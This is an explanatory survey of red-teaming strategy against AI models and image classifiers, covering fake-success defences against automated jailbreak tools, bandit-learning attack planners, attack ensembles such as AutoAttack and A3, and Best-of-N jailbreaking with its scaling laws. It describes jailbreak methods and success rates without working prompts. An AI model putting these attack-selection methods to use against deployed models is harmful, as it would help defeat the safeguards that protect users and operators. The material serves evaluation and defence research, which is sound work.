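*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal sequence of moves against the learning algorithm Hedge in every game. The proof converts a traveling salesman problem, in which any two cities are either 1 or 2 units apart, into a repeated game. A near-optimal plan against Hedge would reveal a near-optimal tour, which is known to be hard to find. In these games, an efficient algorithm falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round, even in long games.

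This result is about the best plan in the hardest games, where the number of options grows with the number of rounds. But a profitable plan can be easy to find, as the switch from top to bottom shows. Assos and colleagues also list settings where others have found efficient methods, including some auctions and games with two choices per player.

A defender may also lack the information needed to exploit an attacker. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study an optimizer who doesn't know the learner's payoffs. They cite an earlier result that, against some mean-based learners, finding even a near-optimal commitment can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of options the optimizer has. They prove that a sufficiently accurate simulator of the learner reduces this to a polynomial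 number in a large class of games. Attackers who use public tools are therefore easier to exploit, because a defender can run the same tools and practice against them.

### False signs of success

A defender can also give the attacker false results. Automated jailbreak tools usually rely on a judge model to score whether each reply is a success, and use those scores to choose what to try next. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) examines a defense that replaces harmful replies with harmless ones that look like successes. Failed attempts are harder to identify reliably from convincing fakes than from ordinary refusals, which are easy to recognize.

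Suppose every prompt would produce a harmful reply without the defense, and the defense misses 5% of these replies. If it refuses whenever it detects harm, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Now suppose the defense sends fakes instead of refusals, and the attacker's judge accepts every real success and 60% of the fakes. Out of every 100 replies, the judge accepts 5 real successes and 57 fakes, so only 8% of the replies it accepts are real. An attacker who can check just one of them by hand therefore succeeds at most 8% of the time, no matter how many prompts they try, and one who can check ten succeeds at most 57% of the time.

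Soosahabi and Namsani tested this defense on two models with 50 harmful requests each. They compared fakes with ordinary refusals and confirmed the real successes independently of the attacker's judge.

| Attack tool | Requests broken when the defense refuses | Requests broken when the defense sends fakes |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 10 and 10 of 50 | 0 and 1 of 50 |
| PAIR | 5 and 5 of 50 | 0 and 0 of 50 |
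| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3 and 8 of 50 | 0 and 0 of 50 |

Against fakes, GPTFuzz reported success on 48 of 50 requests for each model and stopped after about seven iterations on average, compared with 34 or more against refusals. AutoDAN-Turbo is closer to a learning attacker, because it saves strategies that worked and reuses them on later requests. On one of the two models, it ended 45 of 50 runs without reporting any success, real or false. Soosahabi and Namsani think the fakes may have distorted the scores it uses to choose strategies. But the evidence is weak, because AutoDAN-Turbo had only three successes on that model to begin with.

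*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar defense called ProAct. When the protected model refuses a request, a second model writes a reply that falsely looks like a successful attack, and a third checks whether it is convincing. ProAct brought the attack success rate below 5% in 48 of 96 combinations of attack tool, target model and set of harmful requests. Its effect on X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a whole conversation, was uneven. On one set of requests, X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-OSS-20B fell from 100% to 9%, while on another its rate against Llama-3-8B fell only from 79% to 69%. ProAct acts only after a refusal or a warning from another filter, so it does nothing against an attack that triggers neither.

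Zhao and colleagues ran the attack tools with their original settings, which were not designed to handle fakes. These results may overstate the protection, since the randomized image classifiers also looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. An attacker who expects fakes can use a stricter judge or several judges, but Soosahabi and Namsani note that this also makes the attacker discard some real successes. They exclude cases where the attacker can confirm success directly, such as by obtaining a working key. They also did not measure the effect on honest users, who would get misleading answers whenever the defense flagged them by mistake.

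A random mixture chooses each attack without using earlier results, so fake results cannot affect its choices. A fake success can still end the campaign early if the attacker stops the first time an attack appears to work. To benefit from ignoring feedback, the attacker has to keep drawing attacks and check the results some other way.

### The cost of learning

Even with honest feedback, a learner spends attempts finding out which attacks are good. If each payoff is between 0 and 1 and the learning rate is well chosen, Hedge's expected regret over T rounds with K choices is at most

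√((T/2) ln K).

With 10 attacks and 100 rounds, Hedge averages at most about 10.7 fewer successes than the best single attack, or 0.11 per round. If the best attack would have worked 40 times, Hedge is guaranteed only about 29 successes on average. Over 10,000 rounds, the maximum shortfall is about 107, or 0.01 per round.

Hedge requires the result that every attack would have had in each round, including those it did not try. The thief can work this out from where the guard stood, but someone attacking a language model usually sees only the result of the attack they used. The Exp3 algorithm adapts Hedge to this situation. When an attack succeeds, Exp3 divides the payoff by the probability with which it chose that attack, then adds the result to the attack's total. A success from a rarely chosen attack therefore counts for more, which makes up for the rounds in which Exp3 did not try it.

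Learning takes longer when the attacker sees only the result of the attack it tried. For Exp3, an algorithm designed for this setting, the original guarantee limits regret to about 2.63√(TK ln K) over T rounds with K attacks. With 10 attacks and 100 rounds, that limit is 126, which is uninformative because at most 100 successes are possible. Over 10,000 rounds, it is about 0.13 per round. A later analysis lowered the limit to √(2TK ln K), or 0.07 per round over 10,000 rounds, but over 100 rounds it is still 0.68 per round, a weak guarantee for a short campaign.

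These limits apply to the worst case, in which the defender does everything possible to slow the attacker's learning. An attacker can learn much faster against a fixed defense.

### A learning planner in a competition

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, describe a system that learned which attacks to use in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, where teams attacked AI coding assistants built by other teams. Its planner used a rule called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), which picks the attack with the highest value of

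observed success rate + c√(ln n / nᵢ).

Here n is the total number of attempts, nᵢ is the number that used attack i, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that favors attacks the planner has rarely tried.

In the second tournament, the planner had 200 conversations with each of five targets. One of its attacks, Red-DAT, uses a small trained network to steer an attacking language model through a conversation. Horal and colleagues report that the planner left Red-DAT out for some targets after poor early results. Once a planner stops using an attack, it gets no new results that could correct a bad decision. The planner never used Red-DAT against Defenders 1 and 3, although the attack succeeded in 66.7% of 48 conversations with Defender 4. Leaving it out may still have been right, since it succeeded in only 28.5% of conversations with Defender 2 and 8.3% with Defender 5.

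The table compares the planner's other choices with the final scores, leaving out attacks used in fewer than ten conversations. "Escalation" means starting with a harmless coding request and gradually moving to a harmful one.

| Target | Most-used attack | Success rate | Most successful attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | Escalation | 25.2% | Code translation | 43.5% |
| Defender 2 | Code translation | 16.2% | Code completion | 28.6% |
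| Defender 3 | Code translation | 63% | Code translation | 63% |
| Defender 4 | Code translation | 76.7% | Code translation | 76.7% |
| Defender 5 | Escalation | 12.2% | Code translation | 20% |

Against three of the five targets, the attack the planner chose most often was not the most successful one. Against Defender 1, the planner's overall success rate was 30%. An even mixture of escalation and code translation would have reached 34% at the measured rates, though nobody could have known in advance which two attacks to mix. Poor feedback may partly explain the planner's choices. The planner relied on the team's own judge models, while the final scores came from a code analysis tool and human annotators. In a separate test, the judge for malicious code was right 79% of the time.

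Learning did much better in the team's controlled tests against three fixed models. Each test began with 200 conversations that rotated through all the attacks, and the planner then chose the attacks for another 200. Thompson sampling, one of the methods tested, draws a plausible success rate for each attack based on that attack's results so far, then picks the attack with the highest draw.

| Planner | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
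|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Usually the best so far, sometimes a random attack | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Every learning method beat the fixed rotation on every model. Against a fixed defense, a rotation has the same expected success rate as an even random mixture, so these results are strong evidence against mixing evenly when the attacker has time to learn. The rates cover only the second 200 conversations, but including the first 200 doesn't change the result. If the initial rotation also succeeded 29% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Thompson sampling would average about 50% success over all 400 conversations. The gains were smaller on the other two models, where the fixed rotation already did well.

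Learning was slower when the planner had more options. Horal and colleagues also had planners choose among ten categories of harmful goal while attacking Llama 3.1 8B. UCB used the categories almost equally and reached 85%, compared with 84% for a fixed rotation and 87.5% for a method that committed sooner. The size of UCB's bonus may explain the even spread. If c = 2, the value the team used in its test of attack selection, each category has a bonus of 1.36 after 100 conversations spread evenly over the ten. Two success rates can differ by at most 1, so the planner keeps returning to whichever category it has tried least.

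The competition's targets also changed between tournaments. The team's overall score fell from 34.9% in the second tournament to 12.3% in the third, which Horal and colleagues attribute partly to stronger defenders that had adapted to known attacks. A random mixture of the same attacks would probably have scored lower too, because the attacks had become less effective.

### What a no-regret attacker secures

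The strongest argument for learning is that, in a zero-sum game, a no-regret attacker averages at least the value of the game in the long run, whatever the defender does. However often the defender used each setting during a campaign, the minimax theorem guarantees that at least one attack would have averaged the value or more against that mix. A no-regret learner does almost as well as the best single attack, so its average falls below the value by at most its regret per round. This holds even if the defender knows the algorithm and has planned every move in advance.

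A learning attacker also doesn't need to know the success rates beforehand, whereas computing the best mixture requires them. The example below uses attacks A, B, C and D from the worked table, where the value is 45%. The learners' figures come from the regret limits, using the tighter one for Exp3.

| Attacker | Guaranteed over 100 attempts | Guaranteed over 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixture (A and B, evenly) | 45% | 45% |
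| Even mixture of all four | 34% | 34% |
| Hedge, with results for every attack | 37% | 44% |
| Exp3, with its own results only | 12% | 42% |

With full information, Hedge already guarantees more after 100 attempts than the even mixture of all four attacks. Exp3's guarantee overtakes that mixture's after about 900 attempts. Neither learner's guarantee exceeds the best mixture's, but both learners can take advantage of a careless defender.

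In a zero-sum game with accurate feedback, then, the mixture has an advantage only in short campaigns or over badly designed learners. The no-regret guarantee applies to successes as the attacker records them, so a defender who can fake those records can still defeat the learner. Short campaigns are common, since an operator may block an account or fix a weakness long before 10,000 attempts. Hedge normally starts as an even mixture because all its totals are zero, but an attacker who knows something about the success rates can combine the two approaches by starting it from the best mixture for the rates they expect.

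## Why several simple attacks can find more than one strong attack

A mixture can also do well against a defense that never responds, if the attacker gets several attempts at each target. Success then depends on how many targets at least one attack can break. Attacks that fail on different targets can together break far more targets than any of them breaks alone.

### An example with 100 targets

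Suppose a fixed defense protects 100 targets, and each attack either always works on a given target or never does. A strong attack breaks 60 targets. Three weak attacks break 30 each, with no overlap, so together they break 90.

A random mixture of the weak attacks approaches 90 broken targets more slowly, because some draws repeat an attack that has already failed. Each of the 90 breakable targets is vulnerable to only one of the three attacks, and each draw picks one of the other two with probability 2/3. After n draws per target, the mixture has broken 90 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ) targets on average.

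| Attempts per target | Strong attack, repeated | Even mixture of the weak attacks | Weak attacks in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 63 | 90 |
| 10 | 60 | 88 | 90 |

The mixture overtakes the strong attack on the third attempt. Using the weak attacks in turn works even better. Against a fixed defense, the advantage therefore comes from having varied attacks, and drawing them at random only slows the attacker down. Random draws are worth the delay when a defender could otherwise predict the order.

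The result depends heavily on how much the attacks' successes overlap. If all three weak attacks broke the same 30 targets, together they would break only 30. If each attack's successes were independent of the others', together they would break about 66, and the mixture would need six draws per target to overtake the strong attack. The separate success rates are the same in all three cases, so a tester can't use them to work out how many targets the attacks would break together.

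An attack's value to a list is the number of targets it adds. Suppose three weak attacks each break 30 targets, with no overlap, and a strong attack breaks 20 of each 30. A tester has time for only three attacks. The strong attack breaks 60 targets, and two weak attacks add 10 each, for a total of 80. Running the three weak attacks instead breaks 90.

### AutoAttack

Image classification provides a large test of this idea. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a union of four attacks that each look for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. AutoAttack became a standard way to test classifiers and supplies the scores for the RobustBench ranking.

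Two of the attacks follow the gradient of a loss and take smaller steps when progress stalls. One uses the standard loss, whose gradient can vanish when the classifier is very confident, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on how confident the classifier is. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random, using only the scores the classifier returns and no gradients. All four involve a search, but their settings are the same for every defense.

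Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one or two cases (their introduction counts two exceptions, their results one). For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10 percentage points. In the one exception they describe, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the defense's designers had restarted their own attack 180 times. AutoAttack used about as much computation in total as the original evaluations did on average, so extra computation does not explain most of the gap.

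They give two reasons why variety helps. Some defenses make one attack fail almost completely while another still works, and attacks with similar success rates may break different images. The table shows three of their CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each figure is the percentage of images still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The last column is the average of the four attacks, which is the accuracy an attacker would expect after picking one of them at random for each image.

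| Defense | Gradient, standard loss | Gradient, other loss | Smallest change | Random search | All four | One at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images, with extra data | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| Different training loss | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 43.0 |

The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to an image make the output jump and the gradient becomes useless. The smallest-change attack caused no additional errors, leaving accuracy at 79.3%, the same as without any attack. Random search, which needs no gradient, was the most effective attack.

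The first of the two reasons matters far more in these results. Across the 46 classifiers in Croce and Hein's main results, the union never lowered accuracy more than 2.2 points further than its best single attack did. The attacks mostly broke the same images, unlike the weak attacks in the example. Their variety helped because nobody knew in advance which attack a new defense would stop.

The gradient attack with the newer loss nearly made the other three unnecessary. It was always within 12 points of the best attack, while each of the others fell at least 59 points short on some classifier. A tester who knew this could run that attack alone and get nearly the same result on most defenses, but Croce and Hein learned how reliable it was by running all four.

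AutoAttack's success is evidence for using varied attacks, but only indirect evidence for mixing them at random. An attacker who picked one of the four attacks at random for each image would do worse than one who ran all four, on every defense in the table. The gap is small where all four attacks work about equally well and large where some of them fail.

### Random subsets in compiler testing

An example from software testing is closer to a random mixture. Csmith generates random C programs, which testers use to check whether compilers crash. By default, each program may use any language feature Csmith supports. In *Swarm Testing*, Groce, Zhang and colleagues (2012) compared this default with 1,000 random configurations, in which each feature had a one-half chance of being left out. They ran both approaches for a week on 17 versions of five compilers.

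| | All features allowed | Random subsets of features |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 47,477 | 66,699 |
| Share that crashed a compiler | 48% | 24% |
| Distinct crashes found | 73 | 104 |

The default did twice as well per attempt, but the random subsets found 42% more distinct crashes. Of the 120 crashes found in total, 47 came only from the subsets and 16 only from the default. The subsets got more attempts in a week because programs with fewer features are faster to generate and compile. They remained significantly ahead when Groce and colleagues compared equal numbers of programs. A bug that appears in several versions of a compiler may count more than once, but the subsets still led by 56 crashes to 37 when the researchers kept only the buggiest version of each compiler.

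A small example shows why leaving things out can help. A stack is a list where a "push" adds an item and a "pop" removes one. Suppose a stack crashes when it holds more than 32 items. If a tester chooses pushes and pops with equal probability, about 1 test in 370,000 triggers the crash, because the pops keep emptying the stack. If the tester first chooses at random whether each test will use pushes, pops or both, about 1 test in 16 triggers it.

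Compiler bugs show a similar pattern. Among the crashes that Groce and colleagues could analyze, pointers, which refer to locations in memory, made 33% of the bugs more likely to appear and 41% less likely, so no single setting for pointers is best for finding both groups. The researchers had already reported about 400 compiler bugs, yet they write that they had not guessed which features would most often trigger or hide a bug.

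They also tested a file system with a fresh random subset for every test, which makes the method strictly a random mixture. With 5,000 tests each, the mixture detected 123 planted faults and the default detected 113. The mixture also took less time and exercised 60% more distinct paths through the code.

The default configuration was strong because its designers had tuned it for years, but it did not change in response to results during the test. These experiments therefore compare the varied subsets with a well-tuned but fixed attack. They do not show how the subsets would perform against a tester who changed the settings after every crash.

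Random subsets also have weaknesses. If a bug appears only when ten particular features occur together, about one configuration in a thousand can reveal it, so a set of 1,000 has only about a 60% chance of including one. In a test of a small data structure with seven features, one set of 20 random configurations did worse than the default on four of five measures.

A subset also cannot produce a program that Csmith cannot write. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, reported that a million tests had found no crashes or wrong output in the compiler LLVM. After long testing, the remaining bugs are mostly ones the tool cannot reach or reaches very rarely. Similarly, when defenders keep fixing the weaknesses that a list of attacks finds, the list can be left with few weaknesses it is able to find.

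### Combined fuzzers and password guessers

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and modify them further. *EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compared several different fuzzers running together with multiple copies of a single fuzzer. Each group had four processor cores for 24 hours.

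On 24 widely used programs, the combination of fuzzers found 67% more distinct bugs than the best single fuzzer and 140% more than the worst. In another test on real software, including projects that others had already fuzzed heavily, it found 60 new vulnerabilities, while no single fuzzer found more than 35.

Variety explains only part of this gain, because the fuzzers also shared useful inputs every two minutes. Suppose a program crashes only on inputs that pass two checks, and each of two fuzzers can get past a different one. If they run separately, neither finds the crash. If the first fuzzer shares an input that passes its check, the second can modify that input to pass the other check too. A random mixture that doesn't use its earlier results benefits from variety but not from this sharing.

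Combining methods adds little when one is much better than the rest. On four small programs with planted bugs, a fuzzer called QSYM found 1,170 bugs, while none of the three others Chen and colleagues tested found more than 14. Running all four together raised the total only to 1,178. But QSYM explored fewer paths than any other single fuzzer on the 24 larger programs, so its results on the small programs would have been a poor basis for choosing a fuzzer for the larger ones.

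*Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) found that several automated guessing methods together approximate the performance of professional password crackers. Combining methods suits password guessing because a password is broken as soon as any one method guesses it. Professionals can also change their approach as they learn about a set of passwords, so this is some evidence that a varied set of methods can come close to skilled adaptation, though not that it does better.

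### Blind spots that the attacks share

If a defense stops every attack in a union for the same reason, adding more attacks of the same kind does not help.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses by hand, which suggests that this problem is common. For each defense, they read the paper and code, guessed why the original tests might have missed a weakness, and designed an attack to exploit it. Their attacks used existing techniques and were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks the defenses' designers had tried, but they worked better because each was fitted to its defense.

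An attack that suits a defense poorly can fail however long it runs. Tramèr and colleagues found that some designers had tested their defenses with a loss that did not properly measure the attack's success, so even an attack that maximized the loss might not fool the classifier. Because no single strategy worked against all thirteen defenses, they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

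In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built classifiers that exposed a weakness in AutoAttack. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the added network, very briefly. This network hardly changed the images, but it made the gradients useless to an attacker.

AutoAttack defeated this defense because its component attacks were different. In one test on CIFAR-10, its gradient-based attacks left the classifier's accuracy at 75%, but Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such classifiers and used one at random for each query. Square Attack now left accuracy at 74%, probably because it could no longer separate the effect of its own change to the image from the effect of a switch of classifier. Adding gradient attacks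 designed for randomized defenses lowered accuracy only to 70%.

The table compares their best randomized classifiers with the best RobustBench entries at the time. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs. The figures are the percentages of images that the classifiers still labeled correctly.

| Images | Best RobustBench entry, AutoAttack | Randomized classifiers, AutoAttack | Randomized classifiers, adaptive attack |
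|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 74% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 60% | 63% | 0% |

Boytsov and colleagues used a simple adaptive attack. Since the added network hardly changed the images, they calculated the gradient as if the network were not there. An attacker who knew how the classifier worked could therefore make it misclassify almost every image, although the union of attacks made it look better than the best published defenses.

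Boytsov and colleagues used samples of only 200 to 500 images, but the gaps are far too large to be sampling error. AutoAttack still works against some randomized defenses. When they combined three different types of classifier without the added networks, AutoAttack reduced accuracy slightly below the average of the three classifiers attacked separately. The failure required both useless gradients and random switching, which together disabled every attack in AutoAttack. AutoAttack also displays a warning when it detects randomness, though Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss.

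The success rate of a union of attacks is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. A high rate shows that a defense is weak, but the rate may be low only because the union lacks the right attack.

### Automating the search for attacks

Adaptive attacks can be at least partly automated, despite Tramèr and colleagues' claim that they cannot. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues noticed that experts often reuse the same components. They built A3, a tool that searches through combinations of attack methods, settings, losses and ways to bypass parts of a network that obstruct attacks.

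A3 first searches for a version of the classifier that is easier to attack. It then tries 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and tests those on twice as many images, repeating this until one attack remains. It chooses each later attack using only the images that the earlier ones failed on. This usually produces a list of three complementary attacks fitted to one defense.

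Yao and colleagues tested A3 on 24 defenses. On ten of them, it broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more images than AutoAttack. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong, but A3's attacks typically ran twice as fast once it had found them. The table includes three defenses for which they also cite attacks that experts designed by hand. The figures are again accuracy under attack. Two of the defenses use a detector, which tries to recognize and reject altered images.

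| Defense | AutoAttack | A3 | Expert's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 77.6% | 26.9% | 31.6% |
| Detector 2 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all, trained on attacked images | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

A3 beat the experts on Detector 1, but it needed eight attacks. With the usual three, it left accuracy at 39.5%. As a test on k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues removed the method the experts had used, and A3 found a substitute that was almost as good.

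Detector 2 shows why a weak attack can be worth keeping. Strong attacks often make a classifier extremely confident in the wrong answer, and the detector can flag this. A3 selected a weaker attack whose results looked less suspicious. A tester who had discarded attacks for being weaker on average would have lost this one.

A3 can only combine components that someone has given it, and Yao and colleagues expected experts to remain important for inventing new kinds of attack. Its results also depend on how much time it is allowed. On another classifier with the k-winners-take-all defense, accuracy was 64.9% under AutoAttack and only slightly lower, 63.6%, under A3 with its normal time limit. With up to 30 seconds per attack on each image, A3 reduced accuracy to 17.7%, but the search took 26 hours and the attack another 38, compared with less than three hours for AutoAttack.

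A3 is an adaptive attacker, so its results support using a variety of attacks as material for adaptation, but they also show how much a fixed list of attacks can miss.

It gained almost nothing against the strongest defenses in the test, which rely on adversarial training (training on attacked images). On five of these, its results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training remains effective in tests, but that it becomes costly for large models, protects only against the kinds of changes used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A fixed union may therefore be nearly enough for such defenses, because they have no special mechanism for an attacker to bypass.

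Another approach is to choose a fixed list automatically. The method in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most additional images per step of computation. This greedy rule works well because unions have diminishing returns. Adding attacks to the list never increases the number of new images another attack would break, and can reduce it, because the added attacks may already have broken some of the same images.

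Liu and colleagues use this property to prove a guarantee. Let Q* be the best success rate that any list can reach in T steps, and Q the rate of the list so far. Adding the whole of the best list would gain at least Q* − Q in at most T steps. Because of diminishing returns, at least one attack on that list must gain (Q* − Q)/T or more per step when added alone, and the greedy rule picks an attack at least as good. If that attack takes t steps, it leaves at most 1 − t/T of the gap. By the time the list has used all T steps, the remaining gap is at most Q*/e, where e ≈ 2.718, so the greedy list achieves at least

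1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

of the best possible success rate.

In the 100-target example, the tester who started with the strong attack followed the greedy rule and broke 80 targets, which is 89% of the 90 that the best three attacks would have broken. The rule can therefore miss the best list, but there is a limit to how far short it can fall.

Liu and colleagues built their lists by attacking two older classifiers, then used the lists unchanged on 45 leading defenses. In all but one case, the lists did at least as well as existing attack ensembles, including AutoAttack. On 29 defenses, they reduced accuracy below the previous lowest measurement, mostly by small margins. For example, they reduced the accuracy of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defense to 66.53%, compared with 66.58% for AutoAttack.

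The 63% guarantee applies only to the attacks in the pool and the defense used to build the list. The 45 defenses tested included no randomized classifiers, the kind on which AutoAttack had failed so badly.

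## Many cheap random attempts compared with fewer guided ones

Repeating an attack can help even an attacker who has only one kind, because language models sample their answers and can respond differently to the same prompt. Random attempts that each take little compute can therefore compete with guided ones if the attacker can make enough of them and nobody intervenes.

### Success over many attempts

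Requests differ in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes N independent attempts on each request, the expected share of requests broken is

the average over requests of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose p is 1% for half of the requests and 0.01% for the other half. The last column shows what would happen if every request instead had the average rate, about 0.5%.

| Attempts per request | Easy half broken | Hard half broken | All requests broken | All broken if equally hard |
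|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all the easy requests but few of the hard ones. A tester who measured only the average success rate per attempt would predict that 99% of requests had been broken, but the true figure is 55%. For a given average rate, repeated attempts always break a smaller share of requests when the requests vary in difficulty.

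Real requests vary in difficulty, which makes the growth smoother. After N attempts, an attacker has broken most requests whose p is well above 1/N and few whose p is well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. For example, if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the unbroken share is exactly 1/(N + 1).

More generally, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts may follow a power law, aN⁻ᵇ. Every tenfold increase in attempts then divides the share by the same factor, which is about 2 when b = 0.3. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the share follows this power law in long campaigns if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ and, under mild conditions, only if it is. In their data, the chance of failing every time fell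 exponentially with the number of attempts on each request, but the average over requests fell much more slowly because a few requests were extremely hard.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) tested repeated random attacks by sending each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, stopping at the first harmful answer. Each attempt used new random changes to the surface of the text. These changes did not depend on earlier replies, so the method is a random mixture over a very long list of similar attacks.

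The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models at the time. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts per request succeeded on 41% of the requests, while sending each request once, unaltered, succeeded on 0.6%.

Repetition alone does not explain these results. Hughes and colleagues also sent the unaltered requests 500 times each. On three models, the random changes succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as plain resending with the same number of attempts.

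But when the researchers sent successful text prompts again, the prompts produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is far above the typical success rate of a first attempt, so some versions of a request probably work better than others. The researchers found no significant pattern in which changes worked for which requests, and the models could not distinguish successful prompts from failed ones, so an attacker could have learned little from these results.

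The same requests tended to be hard for different models. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. Some requests resist random changes on almost any model, and a different kind of attack would be most useful for those.

Random attempts also worked better when combined with a designed attack. Hughes and colleagues put a prepared text in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its own, this text succeeded on 6.3% of the requests. Adding it to Best-of-N reduced the attempts needed to succeed on 74% of them from about 6,000 to 274.

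### Random changes against trained attackers

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared random text changes with two language models trained to write jailbreaks. All three methods made independent attempts, so the trained models could use what they had learned in training but not learn from failures during the test. The table shows the share of 159 requests that each method successfully jailbroke within 1,000 attempts per request.

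| Attacker | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text changes | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| ADV-LLM (trained) | 75.2% | 100% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (trained) | 99.97% | 98.7% |

On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than random changes on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the 15th. It succeeded on every request against Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model it had trained against. Many random attempts can therefore overtake a trained attacker that is poorly suited to the target. However, Jailbreak-R1, whose training included a stage meant to encourage variety, beat random changes on both models.

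Testers rarely have the budget for 1,000 attempts per request, so Feng and colleagues also forecast these results from 100. They fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the spread of success rates. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for applying the repeated-attempt formula directly to each request's observed rate. The direct method predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, although its true rate may be 0.1%.

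### The dispute over the power law

Hughes and colleagues fitted a slightly different power law, −log(share broken) = aN⁻ᵇ. When the unbroken share is small, this is nearly the same as a power law for that share. From the first 1,000 attempts, they forecast results for up to ten times as many attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

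Llama 3 8B did not fit the power law because its unbroken share fell faster. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request was breakable within the budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the decline. The same happens at the end of the example with two levels of difficulty. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 attempts reduces the unbroken share from 18% to 0.002%, because the remaining requests are all equally hard.

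*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed power law. In tests on small open models, the exponent b rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli attributes this to the logarithms of the success rates following a bell curve, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. Forecasts from 100 attempts to 10,000 based on this curve misjudged the share of requests left unbroken by a factor of about 1.2 on two models, while the Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Most of these tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, though a check that changed the text's characters supported the same structure.

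Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the growth depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's safety training. With a weak attack or none, the unbroken share followed a power law. A strong injected prompt made it fall more like

C × N⁻ᵇ × exp(−mN),

where m is positive if even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of failure. A stronger OpenAI model still followed the power law under attack, while the small Llama-3.2-3B did not.

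Biroli attributes the exponential part to the size of the test. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once that is the only one left, the unbroken share must fall exponentially. In Biroli's data, the exponential decline began later with larger sets of requests. Both explanations may be partly right, because a strong attack also succeeds more often on the hardest request, which makes the exponential decline begin sooner. The dispute matters most to testers who extrapolate far beyond the number of attempts they made.

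### What has to vary

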